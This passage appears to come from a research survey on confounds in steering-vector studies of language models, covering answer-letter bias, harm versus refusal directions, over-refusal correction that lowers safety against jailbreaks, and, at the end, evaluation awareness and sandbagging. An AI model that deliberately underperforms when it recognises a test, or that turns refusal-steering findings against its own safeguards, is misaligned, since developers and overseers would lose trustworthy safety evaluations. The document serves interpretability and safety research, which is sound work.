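Multiple-choice pairs keep the question constant but introduce a nuisance feature, the answer letter. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives a typical pair in which the behaviour is a preference for small immediate rewards. The question offers (A) 100 dollars after a week or (B) 10 dollars right now. The positive text ends in "(B" and the negative text in "(A", and all the earlier tokens are the same.

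The residual stream starts from a representation of the token, so the difference between a pair's activations at the answer letter includes the difference between the letters, regardless of the question. If every positive text ended in B, the effect of the letter could not be separated from that of the behaviour. Assigning the letters at random cancels their effect in the mean difference, but they can still dominate a vector found by PCA, as can exam format when it varies at random.

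### Uneven steering after randomisation

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, took this precaution by randomising which letter marked the positive answer and, where the answers were "Yes" and "No", which word did. They built difference-of-means vectors for 40 datasets, most of them sets of 1,000 questions that a language model had written about a single trait, such as an interest in music or a desire for power. They then steered two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B, at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and measured the difference between the scores of the positive and negative letters at each strength. They define *steerability* as the slope of this difference plotted against steering strength. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the behaviour.

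Slopes varied widely from question to question, and in several datasets almost half were negative. Part of the variation depended on which letter marked the positive answer. The vector for accepting a new, neutral goal worked better when it was B, and a vector for the model's awareness of being a language model when it was A. "Yes" was usually easier to steer towards than "No".

A steering vector that favors one letter can push some answers the wrong way. Suppose a vector raises the score of the positive answer relative to the negative one by $s$, whatever their letters, and also raises B relative to A by $t$, whatever B means. The total effect is $s+t$ when the positive answer is B and $s-t$ when it is A. If $t$ is larger than $s$, steering lowers the positive answer's relative score on the half of a balanced test set where that answer is A. In many real datasets, however, the letters explained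 little of the variation.

Some $t$ can remain in balanced data because an answer that both shows the behaviour and has the letter B may produce an extra shift, and balancing leaves half of this interaction in the vector. The model may also respond differently to the same vector depending on the position of the positive answer. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

Datasets that were easy to steer in one model were mostly easy to steer in the other (rank correlation 0.77), although the models differ in size and training data. Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. If so, a poor contrast set is unlikely to work much better in another model.

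### Which datasets give reliable vectors

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for properties of the training activations that predict reliability. They built vectors for 36 of these datasets in Llama-2-7B-Chat, with 250 pairs per vector and 500 test questions. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the test questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

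Two measures predicted which datasets would do well. *Directional agreement* is the average cosine similarity between the difference within each pair and the mean difference. *Separability* is the distance between the two groups along the steering vector, relative to their spread:

$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}},$$

where $m$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each group's positions on that line. Steering was stronger, and backfired less often, in datasets with high values on either measure.

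Braun's thesis also compares the length of each pair's difference with the length of the mean difference. A typical difference is about twice as long as the mean in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. By Pythagoras' theorem, the part that averages out is about 1.7 times the length of the remaining part for the most steerable datasets and at least 3.9 times for the least steerable. Randomised letters contribute to the part that averages out, so Braun treats the letter bias as one instance of a wider problem, in which the pairs' differences point in different directions.

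Both measures, like other tests of whether pairs share a direction, would also be high if all the positive texts ended in B and the vector encoded only the letter. The evidence is correlational and comes from one model.

Braun and colleagues also compared seven kinds of training prompt, which used different combinations of an answer letter at the end, an instruction for or against the behaviour, and five worked examples. Three of the seven had no answer letter at the end. The resulting vectors pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but none was clearly better than the others, and steering still had the opposite of the intended effect on 29% to 43% of test questions. Leaving out the final letter therefore did not make steering reliable, at least on test questions that asked for a letter or a yes or no.

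### One vector under six answer keys

One can test whether a vector encodes a letter or a meaning by keeping the vector fixed and changing what the letters stand for. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* with NormBank, a collection of judgements about whether a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. For example, cooking food on a boat is labelled taboo for an engineer and expected for a chef. The two texts in each pair share the setting and behaviour and differ only in details such as the person's role.

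Each prompt describes the situation, lists "A. taboo", "B. normal" and "C. expected", and ends with "Answer:", where the researchers read the activation. Unlike the pairs of Panickssery and colleagues, these prompts don't include an answer letter. The letter can still enter the vector because the model is about to write it. For a vector from taboo to expected, the correct answer is C for every positive text and A for every negative one, so the contrast can't separate the letter from its meaning.

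The researchers built vectors for three contrasts (taboo to normal, taboo to expected, and normal to expected) in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They built each vector from up to 2,048 pairs and tested it on up to 512 pairs whose combinations of setting and behaviour had not appeared in training. There are six ways to match the three labels to the three answer letters, the original key and five new ones.

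Take the new key A = expected, B = taboo, C = normal, and the vector from taboo to expected. If the vector encodes the meaning, it should now raise A relative to B. If it encodes the letters, it should still raise C relative to A. With $\Delta s$ for the change that steering causes in the log-probability of a letter, the two effects are

$$\text{semantic-label effect} = \Delta s(\mathrm{A}) - \Delta s(\mathrm{B}), \qquad \text{extraction-index effect} = \Delta s(\mathrm{C}) - \Delta s(\mathrm{A}).$$

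The *semantic-label effect* compares the letters that currently stand for the target and source labels, and the *extraction-index effect* compares the letters that stood for them when the researchers built the vector. The two effects are equal under the original key. The table shows averages over the four models and three contrasts, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length.

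| Meaning of A / B / C | Extraction-index effect (old letters) | Semantic-label effect (current meaning) |
|---|---|---|
| taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

An effect of 3.00 multiplies the odds of the old target letter against the old source letter by about 20. Under the same key, an effect of −0.33 means steering slightly lowered the odds of the label it was supposed to promote. A researcher who tested only the original key would have measured an effect of 4.63 and concluded that the vector worked.

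The vector does contain some meaning. Suppose its effect is the sum of a push on letters and a push on meanings. The last three keys in the table each swap two labels and leave the third in place, so averaging over them cancels the push on letters out of the semantic-label effect and the push on meanings out of the extraction-index effect. The averages are 0.92 for meaning and 3.63 for letters. Their sum, 4.55, is close to the 4.63 under the original key, which suggests that letters accounted for about four fifths of the apparent success.

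### Letters, rows and numerals

In this test, A was always in the top row, so a preference for C could have been a preference for the bottom of the list. Gao and colleagues therefore combined the six keys with six row orders and three sets of answer symbols (A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3), for 108 conditions per vector. They matched the symbols by position in their series, so C, Z and 3 count as the same index. A third measure, the *extraction-row effect*, compares the symbols now in the rows that the target and source labels originally occupied.

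| Model | Current meaning | Old index | Old row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.20 | 1.55 | 1.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 2.02 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.09 |

The index mattered more than the row in all four models. It also mattered more than the meaning in three of them, but not in Qwen. (These figures include no correction for random vectors, so they are not comparable in size with those in the previous table.)

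Much of the effect depends on the particular letters used. In Mistral, the index effect was 4.68 with A/B/C, 0.97 with X/Y/Z and 0.32 with 1/2/3, and the other models also showed large drops. So Gao and colleagues do not claim that the models represent an abstract "third option".

The models may have failed to apply the new keys, since without steering they classified only 47% to 51% of the NormBank items correctly on average, compared with 33% for guessing. To check this, the researchers kept only the 62 of 72 combinations of key and symbols that a model had understood in a separate quiz. They also repeated the analysis on 309 pairs that the unsteered models had solved under all six lettered keys, and the index effect still exceeded the meaning effect by 0.43.

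### Where the letter preference sits

The balance between letter and meaning depends on the layer. Gao and colleagues built vectors at four depths and rescaled them to the same length. They measured the effects under the five new keys as changes in probability, which is a different scale from the one used above.

| Depth in the model | Extraction-index effect | Lead over the semantic-label effect |
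|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.065 | −0.061 |
| 62.5% | 0.130 | 0.098 |
| 75% | 0.215 | 0.236 |
| 87.5% | 0.160 | 0.208 |

On average, the meaning of the answers outweighed their letters halfway through the models, but this reversed from 62.5% of the depth onwards. The reversal came later in Qwen and Gemma than in Llama and Mistral. The main experiment used layers at about 75% depth. Panickssery and colleagues steered the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 at an earlier depth than any of these, but their pairs end in the answer letter itself, so this comparison does not show that their vectors are free of letter effects.

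The letter preference also depends on the token at which the activation is read. When the researchers read the activation at the end of the scenario, before the question and answer options, and added the resulting vector at the usual place, the extraction-index effect fell from 0.218 to 0.004. This removed the artifact but did not yield a good vector for social norms. The semantic-label effect fell from 0.017 to 0.007, and the vector hardly changed the answers.

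To find the part of the vector responsible, Gao and colleagues took a set of training prompts and calculated, for each one, the direction in which a small change in the activation would most increase the preference for one letter over another. Between 4 and 16 such directions, depending on the model, captured over 90% of this sensitivity. They then split each steering vector into its component in the space spanned by these directions and the remainder. The component had 15.4% of the vector's squared length but kept 96.3% of the extraction-index effect, while the remainder kept 1.0%.

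The letter component was chosen for its influence on letters, so its effect on them is less informative than how little the rest of the vector did. On its own, the remainder barely changed the answer probabilities, and it promoted the right meaning no better than the full vector did. The researchers also built a vector of the same length directly from the letter sensitivities, and it showed the same pattern about twice as strongly. Most of a steering vector's length can therefore have almost no effect on the test that researchers use to judge it.

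The search for attention heads had the same problem. Using the head-ranking method of Li and colleagues, the researchers steered only the 32 or 48 heads whose probes best told the labels apart. They excluded Llama because steering the selected heads did not raise the target label even under the original key, although its best probe was 78.5% accurate. In the other three models, the extraction-index effect ranged from 6.26 to 7.34 under the new keys, while the semantic-label effect ranged from −3.05 to 1.71. By the same calculation as before, meaning accounts for about 6% of the effect and letters for the rest.

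This result affects claims about where a model represents social norms. Because the training data has only one answer key, each letter always goes with the same meaning, and the probes can't separate the two either. A list of "norm heads" from this search would therefore probably include many heads that only help the model write a letter.

### Tasks and models that follow meaning

On Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of actions labelled bad, ok or good, the vectors followed the meaning of the labels. The semantic-label effect was positive under all five new keys and always larger than the extraction-index effect (under one key, the changes in probability were 0.196 and 0.102). The pairs were less well matched than in NormBank, since a bad action and a good one can differ in every respect.

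The difference may not be due to the task, however. For Social Chemistry, Gao and colleagues steered at a higher strength and, in Llama, Mistral and Gemma, at layers about halfway through the model. Meaning was also ahead at that depth on NormBank. Testing Social Chemistry at 75% depth in all four models would help show whether the task explains the difference.

Qwen was a stronger exception when the researchers repeated the experiment with MNLI, a benchmark in which a model judges whether a hypothesis follows from a premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The pairs shared a premise, and the layers and strength matched the main experiment. Averaged over the new keys, the letters led by 3.09 in Gemma, 2.65 in Mistral and 1.27 in Llama, but the meaning led by 1.97 in Qwen.

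How well the models do the task without steering explains at most part of the difference in their letter effects. Qwen was among the best, with 61% to 83% of answers correct depending on the key, while Mistral got 36% to 45% right. If a model understands the task poorly, its vector might contain little besides the letter. But Gemma got 64% to 67% right and had the strongest letter effect.

Varying the key during construction shifts the vector's effect from the letters towards the meaning. Gao and colleagues built one vector under each of the six keys, averaged them, and rescaled the result to the original length. In the test with 108 conditions, the letters led by 0.58 on average with the original vector, while the meaning led by 0.96 with the new one. Mistral was the only model where the letters still led, by 0.17. On the usual test, the effect under the original key fell from 4.62 to 1.26,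 but the effect rose from 2.85 to 3.91 when the model had to write the label out as a word. The lettered conditions used the same six keys as the construction, so they do not test the vector on an unfamiliar format.

### From chosen letters to written answers

A vector can pass the letter test without changing what a model writes. Gao and colleagues recreated Panickssery and colleagues' vectors for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth) in the two smaller Llama 2 chat models. Swapping the letters A and B left the effects of the hallucination and refusal vectors at 0.94 to 1.10 times their original size, so these two vectors evidently reflected the content of the answers.

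The researchers then had the models answer open questions, and three other language models scored the 918 responses from 0 to 10. The scores agreed closely with human ratings on a sample of 180.

| Behaviour | Change in the multiple-choice score | Change in the rating of written answers (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, 13B model | 3.81 | 2.72 (1.66 to 3.82) |
| Hallucination, 7B model | 2.82 | 0.29 (−0.65 to 1.24) |
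| Refusal, 13B model | 3.76 | 0.10 (−0.16 to 0.44) |
| Refusal, 7B model | 2.80 | −0.36 (−0.96 to 0.04) |
| Sycophancy, 13B model | −0.66 | 0.49 (−0.04 to 1.13) |
| Sycophancy, 7B model | −0.29 | 1.74 (1.00 to 2.55) |

The refusal vector made both models much more likely to choose the refusing answer, but not to refuse in writing. The sycophancy vector had no useful effect on multiple-choice questions but made the 7B model's written answers clearly more sycophantic. The steering strength was twice as high for written answers, so weak steering does not explain why the refusal vector failed on them. Since the answer letters do not explain this failure either, the multiple-choice format must affect the result in other ways too.

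### When every success has the same label

A related fault arises when researchers try to correct a model's reasoning with a vector built from its successes and failures. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) studied Llama-3.2-1B on questions with two possible answers, entailment and contradiction. The model answered "entailment" nearly every time. It therefore got almost all the entailment items right, for instance that if Alice is a friend of Bob, then Bob is a friend of Alice. But it detected none of 4,957 contradictions, such as the claim that Alice is married to Alice when the premise is that she is married to Bob.

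For the steering vector they subtracted the average activation of failures from that of successes. An appendix describes both groups as contradiction items, 100 that the model got right with the help of examples in the prompt and 100 that it got wrong without them. This matches the type of question, but every success ends in the word "contradiction" and every failure in "entailment". Yuan and Vlachos call this the *label-outcome confound*. (Their main text describes the groups differently, as correct and incorrect answers in general. Outcome and label would still coincide, but the vector would then point towards "entailment", which does not fit the results.)

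When they applied the vector only to contradiction items, accuracy rose to 100%. Their *cross-rule transfer* test applies the same vector to related questions that use the same labels and that the model already answers well. On 500 entailment items, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4% because the model answered "contradiction" 298 times. On a selection of MNLI items where the model had been at least 95% accurate, a vector built from MNLI failures reduced accuracy to 35.4%.

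The timing of the intervention supports their diagnosis. The model wrote out its reasoning before giving a label. Steering only at the label produced the full gain on contradiction items, while steering only during the reasoning produced none. Yuan and Vlachos also found that adding a constant to the score of the label word gave the same accuracy as the vector on three other reasoning benchmarks. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because with the vector Llama answered "contradiction" to every question on those benchmarks, and any method that did the same would have had the same accuracy.

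The results for different steering strengths are inconsistent. Yuan and Vlachos write that no strength restored the contradictions without ruining the entailments, but one of their tables shows perfect accuracy at strengths from 0.25 to 1.0 and a collapse only at 1.5, the strength they used. If the table is right, a lower strength might have passed the transfer test. That would not prove that the reasoning had improved, because if the model already scored "contradiction" slightly higher on items where it was the correct answer than on other items, a small constant bonus to that score would be enough to correct every answer. Failing the test is therefore good evidence of a label bias, but a steering method could have one and still pass.

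As one remedy, Yuan and Vlachos suggest balancing successes and failures by class. Ideally, half of the successes and half of the failures would end in "contradiction". Almost no such texts exist for this model, because without help it never answered "contradiction" correctly, and it wrongly answered "contradiction" on only two of the 500 entailment items. A researcher also can't hold both the true label and the model's answer constant, since together they determine whether the answer is correct.

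## Refusal and the harmfulness of the request

A chat model usually refuses a request because the request is harmful, so harm is a possible confounder, like severe asthma in the dispute over fenoterol. A vector built from refused and answered requests may represent the model's recognition of harm, its decision to refuse, or a mixture of the two. Models sometimes answer harmful requests and refuse harmless ones, so a researcher can separate the two effects by collecting texts for all four combinations of harm and refusal.

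### How the standard contrast set leaves two cells empty

The best-known contrast set for refusal comes from *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (Arditi et al., 2024). The harmful instructions came from collections such as AdvBench, which researchers wrote to test models' safeguards, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday tasks. For each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, Arditi and colleagues subtracted the mean activation on harmless instructions from the mean on harmful ones. They did this at different layers and at the template tokens between the request and the reply, then kept the direction that controlled refusal best on separate requests. Adding this direction to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests.

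Their code also drops harmful instructions that the model seems likely to answer and harmless ones that it seems likely to refuse, based on the probability of words that typically open a refusal. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) still uses the harmful/harmless contrast, building its refusal direction from 450 AdvBench and 450 Alpaca prompts.

To see what the filter does, suppose a researcher sends a model 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, with these results.

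| | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 |
| Harmless | 50 | 950 |

Let $a$ be the effect of harm on the activation and $r$ the effect of refusal, and assume the two effects add. The model refuses 90% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones, so the harmful average minus the harmless average is $a + 0.85\,r$. The filter removes the 100 harmful requests that the model answered and the 50 harmless ones that it refused, and the difference becomes $a + r$.

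The filter has a sensible purpose, since it keeps the clear examples and slightly strengthens the refusal signal. But in the remaining texts harm and refusal always agree, so the two labels are aliased. Subtracting answered from refused requests within the harmful row would give $r$, and subtracting harmless from harmful requests within the answered column would give $a$. Both subtractions need the 100 answered harmful requests. (The 50 refused harmless requests would serve equally well in the other row and column.)

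This is selection bias, because whether a request enters the contrast set depends on how the model responded to it. If a model refused half of all requests at random, the filter would still keep only the harmful requests it refused and the harmless ones it answered, so harm and refusal would agree perfectly in the contrast set. The difference of means would again be $a + r$, even though harm had no influence on the model's refusals.

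Sorting the original 2,000 requests by refusal does not solve the problem either. About 95% of the refused requests are harmful, compared with 10% of the answered ones, so the refused average minus the answered average is $r + 0.85\,a$. If $a$ and $r$ are perpendicular and equally long, this vector has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the harmful-minus-harmless vector, and the data would support calling it either a harm vector or a refusal vector.

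Whether $a$ is a nuisance depends on the research question. A study of everything that happens between reading a dangerous request and declining it should include the recognition of harm, so matching the prompts on harm would be overmatching. But a study that claims to have found the decision to refuse needs to compare prompts matched on harm.

### Two token positions and all four cells

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected harmful and harmless requests, with both refused and answered examples of each. All were plain instructions without jailbreaks. They studied chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 and compared activations at two tokens, the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt, after the template tokens that close the user's turn.

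At each position, they computed one centre for the refused harmful requests and another for the answered harmless ones, the two groups that filtering by outcome would keep. They then checked which centre was closer to each of the other two groups, the answered harmful requests and the refused harmless ones.

| Position | Answered harmful requests are closer to | Refused harmless requests are closer to | Grouping follows |
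|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the instruction | refused harmful | answered harmless | harm |
| Last token of the prompt | answered harmless | refused harmful | refusal |

Zhao and colleagues also examined the other template tokens and a few tokens before them. Only the last token of the instruction placed both exceptional groups according to harm in every model.

In the additive model, this test shows which effect is larger. Answered harmful requests differ from answered harmless ones by $a$ and from refused harmful ones by $r$. When $a$ is longer than $r$, answered harmful requests are therefore closer to the refused harmful centre, and refused harmless requests are closer to the answered harmless centre. The smaller effect need not be zero. If $a$ has length 2, $r$ has length 1, and they are perpendicular, the test groups both kinds of request by harmfulness, yet refusal accounts for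 a fifth of the squared length of $a + r$.

For steering, Zhao and colleagues took a *harmfulness direction* from the last token of the instruction, by subtracting the centre of the harmless cluster from that of the harmful one, and a *refusal direction* from the last token of the prompt. They report that the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1 in Llama 2. This suggests that the directions have different meanings but does not prove it, because a model could represent the same information in different directions at different tokens.

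The exceptional requests also have a selection problem. A model may answer a harmful request because it fails to recognise the harm, and refuse a harmless one because it wrongly judges it harmful. The activations at the end of the prompt could then reflect the model's judgement of harm, and the table would look the same. Zhao and colleagues raise this counterargument. The result at the earlier token is evidence against it, because the same requests fell on the correct side there, but the model's judgement might change while it processes the template.

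The same difficulty affects comparisons within a single row. In a 2026 undergraduate thesis at Dartmouth College, Xu compares harmful requests that a model refused with harmful ones that it answered. Both groups are labeled "harmful", but the answered requests may well be milder or less obviously dangerous, in which case part of $a$ remains in the difference.

### Asking about harm during steering

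Zhao and colleagues designed a *reply inversion task* to separate the model's judgment of harm from refusal. After the request, they add a question asking whether it could cause harm, and tell the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A harmful request, which the model would refuse in ordinary chat, should therefore lead it to agree, so a direction that represents harm and one that promotes refusal should have opposite effects on the answer.

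For a request to make a cake, the model answered "No" without steering. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". The refusal direction can still change answers in this setting. For a request to make a bomb, adding it changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", whereas a direction that represented harmfulness would have reinforced "Certainly".

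Adding the harmfulness direction in ordinary chat made all three models refuse harmless requests. If the direction merely promoted words of agreement, it would have made them more compliant, so a preference for particular words does not explain this direction either. A change in how harmful the request seems to the model accounts for both results.

The meaning of the refusal direction is less clear. In a discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* on the forum LessWrong, a reader noted that the "refusal rate" in this task seemed to be the rate of "No" answers, and that answering "No" to a question is different from declining to answer it. One of the researchers confirmed this and said that "refusal" refers to the direction's effect of eliciting words of refusal, perhaps without any deeper decision to decline. The researcher added that when the prompt does not require "Certainly"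 or "No", the steered model sometimes declines and sometimes answers with something like "No".

This ambiguity also comes from the contrast set. A model that is about to refuse is usually also about to write "I can't" or "Sorry", so the decision and the opening words coincide, much as the answer letters coincided with their meanings in NormBank. To separate them, the contrast set would need refusals that begin differently, such as a reply that turns to a safer topic, and answers that begin with "No" but do not decline anything.

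### What changes when the cells are filled

The two additional groups show that the token largely determines whether the same subtraction captures harm or refusal. With only refused harmful and answered harmless requests, a researcher would find that these two groups separate at both tokens and that both directions make the model refuse. The researcher would naturally conclude that there is a single refusal direction and that the choice of token is a technical detail.

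The harmfulness and refusal directions both still come from the standard contrast. Zhao and colleagues separated the two effects by changing the token, and they used the exceptional requests to find out what each direction had captured. Arditi and colleagues searched only the template tokens, where refusal appears to dominate by the end of the prompt, so their "refusal direction" may well represent refusal. If it does, that is because of the token position they chose, since their contrast set could not have distinguished refusal from harmfulness.

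The same problem affects searches for components. Suppose a researcher ranks attention heads by how well they separate harmful from harmless requests at the last token of the instruction. The top of the list will probably contain heads that respond to harm whether or not the model refuses. If the contrast set has only harmful requests that the model refuses and harmless requests that it answers, the ranking won't distinguish these heads from the ones involved in the decision to refuse.

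The difference also matters for detecting dangerous requests. Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, that classifies a request by its internal harm cluster. They report that, on Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of prompts that use persuasion to obtain a harmful answer, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to recognise unsafe content. A detector that used activations from the end of the prompt would probably miss many of these requests, because those activations reflect the model's decision to answer.

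*HARC* (2026) also reports separable directions for harmfulness and refusal. It builds on this separation by fine-tuning models to couple the two directions in both the prompt and the reply, so that recognising harm leads more reliably to refusal.

### Whether successful steering settles the meaning

Arditi and colleagues reasoned that if models have a single feature for "should refuse", adding it should induce refusal, and adding their direction did. One might argue that this intervention already showed what the direction was. It is better evidence than a probe's accuracy.

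But other hypotheses make the same prediction. The harmfulness direction also induces refusal, even though its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is low in Llama 2. If a model recognises harm first and then decides to refuse, intervening on either step produces the same visible result. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) identify several directions that drive refusal independently of one another, so a direction that induces refusal need not be the only "should refuse" feature.

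Successful steering shows that a direction affects refusal, but identifying what the direction represents requires a test in which the possible meanings predict different results. The reply inversion task distinguishes harm from refusal in this way, though it does not separate a decision to decline from a preference for words like "No".

### Vocabulary and grammar

AdvBench and Alpaca prompts differ in vocabulary as well as in harmfulness and refusal. Harmful requests mention weapons, drugs and malware, and a probe can detect those words without detecting harm itself. Maruyama and Pace, in *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, tested this at 39 stages in the training of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model. At each stage, they computed a direction from everyday Alpaca prompts to harmful prompts and measured how well it separated new prompts from the same two sources.

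The AUROC was already about 0.9 or higher near the start of training, when the model could not have learned what harm is. When a language model reworded the test prompts without changing their meaning, the early scores fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. Scores on the reworded prompts rose as training progressed, so the later model did learn something beyond vocabulary. The post is informal and exploratory, but the result from the nearly untrained model is hard to explain except by surface features of the text.

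Maruyama and Pace also tried harmless prompts made by replacing only the dangerous content in harmful ones. With these prompts, the nearly untrained model scored between about 0.5 and 0.7. When the harmless prompts were also rephrased, the high early scores returned, presumably because the two groups now differed in sentence structure. Rewording one half of a contrast set can therefore remove one nuisance feature but add another.

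A 2026 forum post, *The refusal direction in LLMs is not about danger*, argues that the direction tracks grammar more than harmful content. The post derives a direction from reply phrases such as "I can't" and "Of course", then tests it in nine models on 20 sets of four sentences. Each set has a command and a statement about something harmful, and the same pair about something neutral. One set, for example, asks for a tutorial on making a bomb or a candle, and describes each object. Grammar explained far more of the variation along the direction than content did (partial η², a measure of explained variation, was 0.638 for grammar and 0.083 for content).

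This does not overturn the earlier results, because the direction comes from different texts. AdvBench and Alpaca both consist largely of instructions, so grammar should differ much less between them. The author also built a second direction using only commands that differ in content, and content explained almost nothing along it (0.006). The author infers that harmfulness may not be a linear feature. But this direction is the first principal component of the harmful-minus-neutral differences, and the formula in the post does not alternate the signs of these differences, so this direction would miss any effect of harm that all the pairs share.

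### Finding the concepts without labelling them

To cross harm with refusal, a researcher must think of both labels in advance. In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues try to discover the relevant concepts from the model's behaviour instead. They call a concept *causally differentiating* between two behaviours if changing it is necessary to turn one into the other, and sufficient for at least some inputs. Suppose a model predicts from short biographies whether people earn six-figure salaries, and answers yes for lawyers and no for painters, whatever their gender. Occupation then differentiates between these two behaviours. If the model's answers for accountants depend on gender, then gender differentiates between the yes and no answers for accountants.

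Their method trains a small network $\tau$ that compresses the model's activation $g(x)$ into a few numbers, $z = \tau(g(x))$. These numbers must predict the class of behaviour, which forces the network to discard irrelevant information. They must also satisfy a sparsity condition: for any two classes $k$ and $l$, some pair of examples differs in only one coordinate,

$$z_l = z_k + \delta_{kl}, \qquad \delta_{kl} \text{ having a single nonzero entry.}$$

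Without this condition, any rotation of the coordinates would predict behaviour equally well, and each coordinate could mix several concepts. Goyal and colleagues prove that if the model's behaviour has this structure, the method recovers the true concepts, apart from their order and scale.

A test of the method used real biographies with simulated answers, so that the true concepts, gender and occupation, were known. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the recovered coordinates had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true concepts, compared with 0.54 for the same kind of network without the sparsity condition and 0.51 for a sparse autoencoder, a common tool for extracting learned features. But the simulation satisfied the sparsity condition by design, which favours the method.

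The refusal experiment gave Llama-3.1-8B harmful requests, harmless requests, and harmless requests that look dangerous, called *pseudo-harmful*. It divided the requests into three classes by the probability of refusal and gave the network no labels for harmfulness. With two coordinates and the sparsity condition, the three kinds of request separated along the axes. Without the condition, harmful and pseudo-harmful requests differed along both coordinates.

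Goyal and colleagues interpret one axis as harmfulness and the other as topic. If they are right, the harmful-minus-harmless vector contains a third factor, an alarming subject, which pseudo-harmful requests share with harmful ones. This interpretation is less certain than the separation itself, because it rests on a plot of where the requests fall. There is no ground truth here, and the three kinds of request come from different collections, so wording or source could also distinguish them.

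### Side effects of correcting over-refusal

Models often refuse pseudo-harmful requests. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, give the example of someone who asks how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. A vector meant to correct such *over-refusal* should not affect refusals of harmful requests, so it must separate the two kinds of refusal.

Goyal and Daumé distinguish three kinds of *specificity*, meaning that steering changes only what it is meant to change. Steering has general specificity if it preserves fluency and unrelated abilities such as arithmetic. It has control specificity if it preserves a closely related behaviour, here the refusal of plainly harmful requests. It has robust specificity if that related behaviour also survives a change in the prompts, which they tested by putting jailbreaks, texts designed to get around a model's safeguards, in front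 of the same harmful requests.

One study compared five steering methods in four models with up to 8 billion parameters. To protect appropriate refusals, the positive texts for four of the methods included harmful requests with refusals, as well as benign requests with helpful replies. The negative texts were refusals of pseudo-harmful requests. Including harmful requests only among the positive texts unbalances the contrast set. If the three positive groups are equally large, a third of the positive texts contain harmful requests and none of the negative texts do, so the difference of means includes a third of the effect of harmfulness.

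The table shows the results for the difference of means, before and after steering. The safety score runs from 0 to 1 and comes from a separate model that evaluates whether the replies are harmful.

| Model | Share of pseudo-harmful requests answered | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 0.84 → 0.92 | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.27 |
| Qwen, 7B | 0.84 → 0.94 | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
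| Llama, 3B | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| Gemma, 2B | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

On plain harmful requests, the vector looks fairly specific. With jailbreaks, safety fell by between 0.05 and 0.30 in every combination of the four models and five methods, including this vector. A plainly harmful request may produce such a strong tendency to refuse that a moderate shift towards compliance makes no visible difference, while a disguised request produces a weaker tendency that the same shift can overcome. If so, testing on the kind of harmful request used in the contrast set would hide the side effect.

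The fifth method, partial orthogonalisation, tries to separate the two kinds of refusal geometrically. It takes the difference between pseudo-harmful and harmless requests as the direction of false refusal and the difference between harmful and harmless requests as the direction of true refusal, then makes the first perpendicular to the second. Safety with jailbreaks still fell by 0.09 to 0.25. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger et al.) suggests one possible reason, showing that perpendicular directions can still affect each other when a researcher intervenes on them. The true-refusal direction is also the same harmful-minus-harmless difference as before, which mixes harm, topic and refusal, so making another vector perpendicular to it does not guarantee that the vector is free of any one of them.

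## Evaluation awareness and benchmark format

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) defines *evaluation awareness* as a model's ability to recognise that an interaction is part of an evaluation rather than *deployment*, meaning real use. Researchers can sort requests by whether the model refused them, because refusals are visible in its replies, but evaluation awareness often isn't visible there.

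Developers rely on tests to decide whether a model is safe to release, and the results mislead them if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. For example, it might hide a dangerous skill by answering badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often referred to being tested that the results would have been unreliable.

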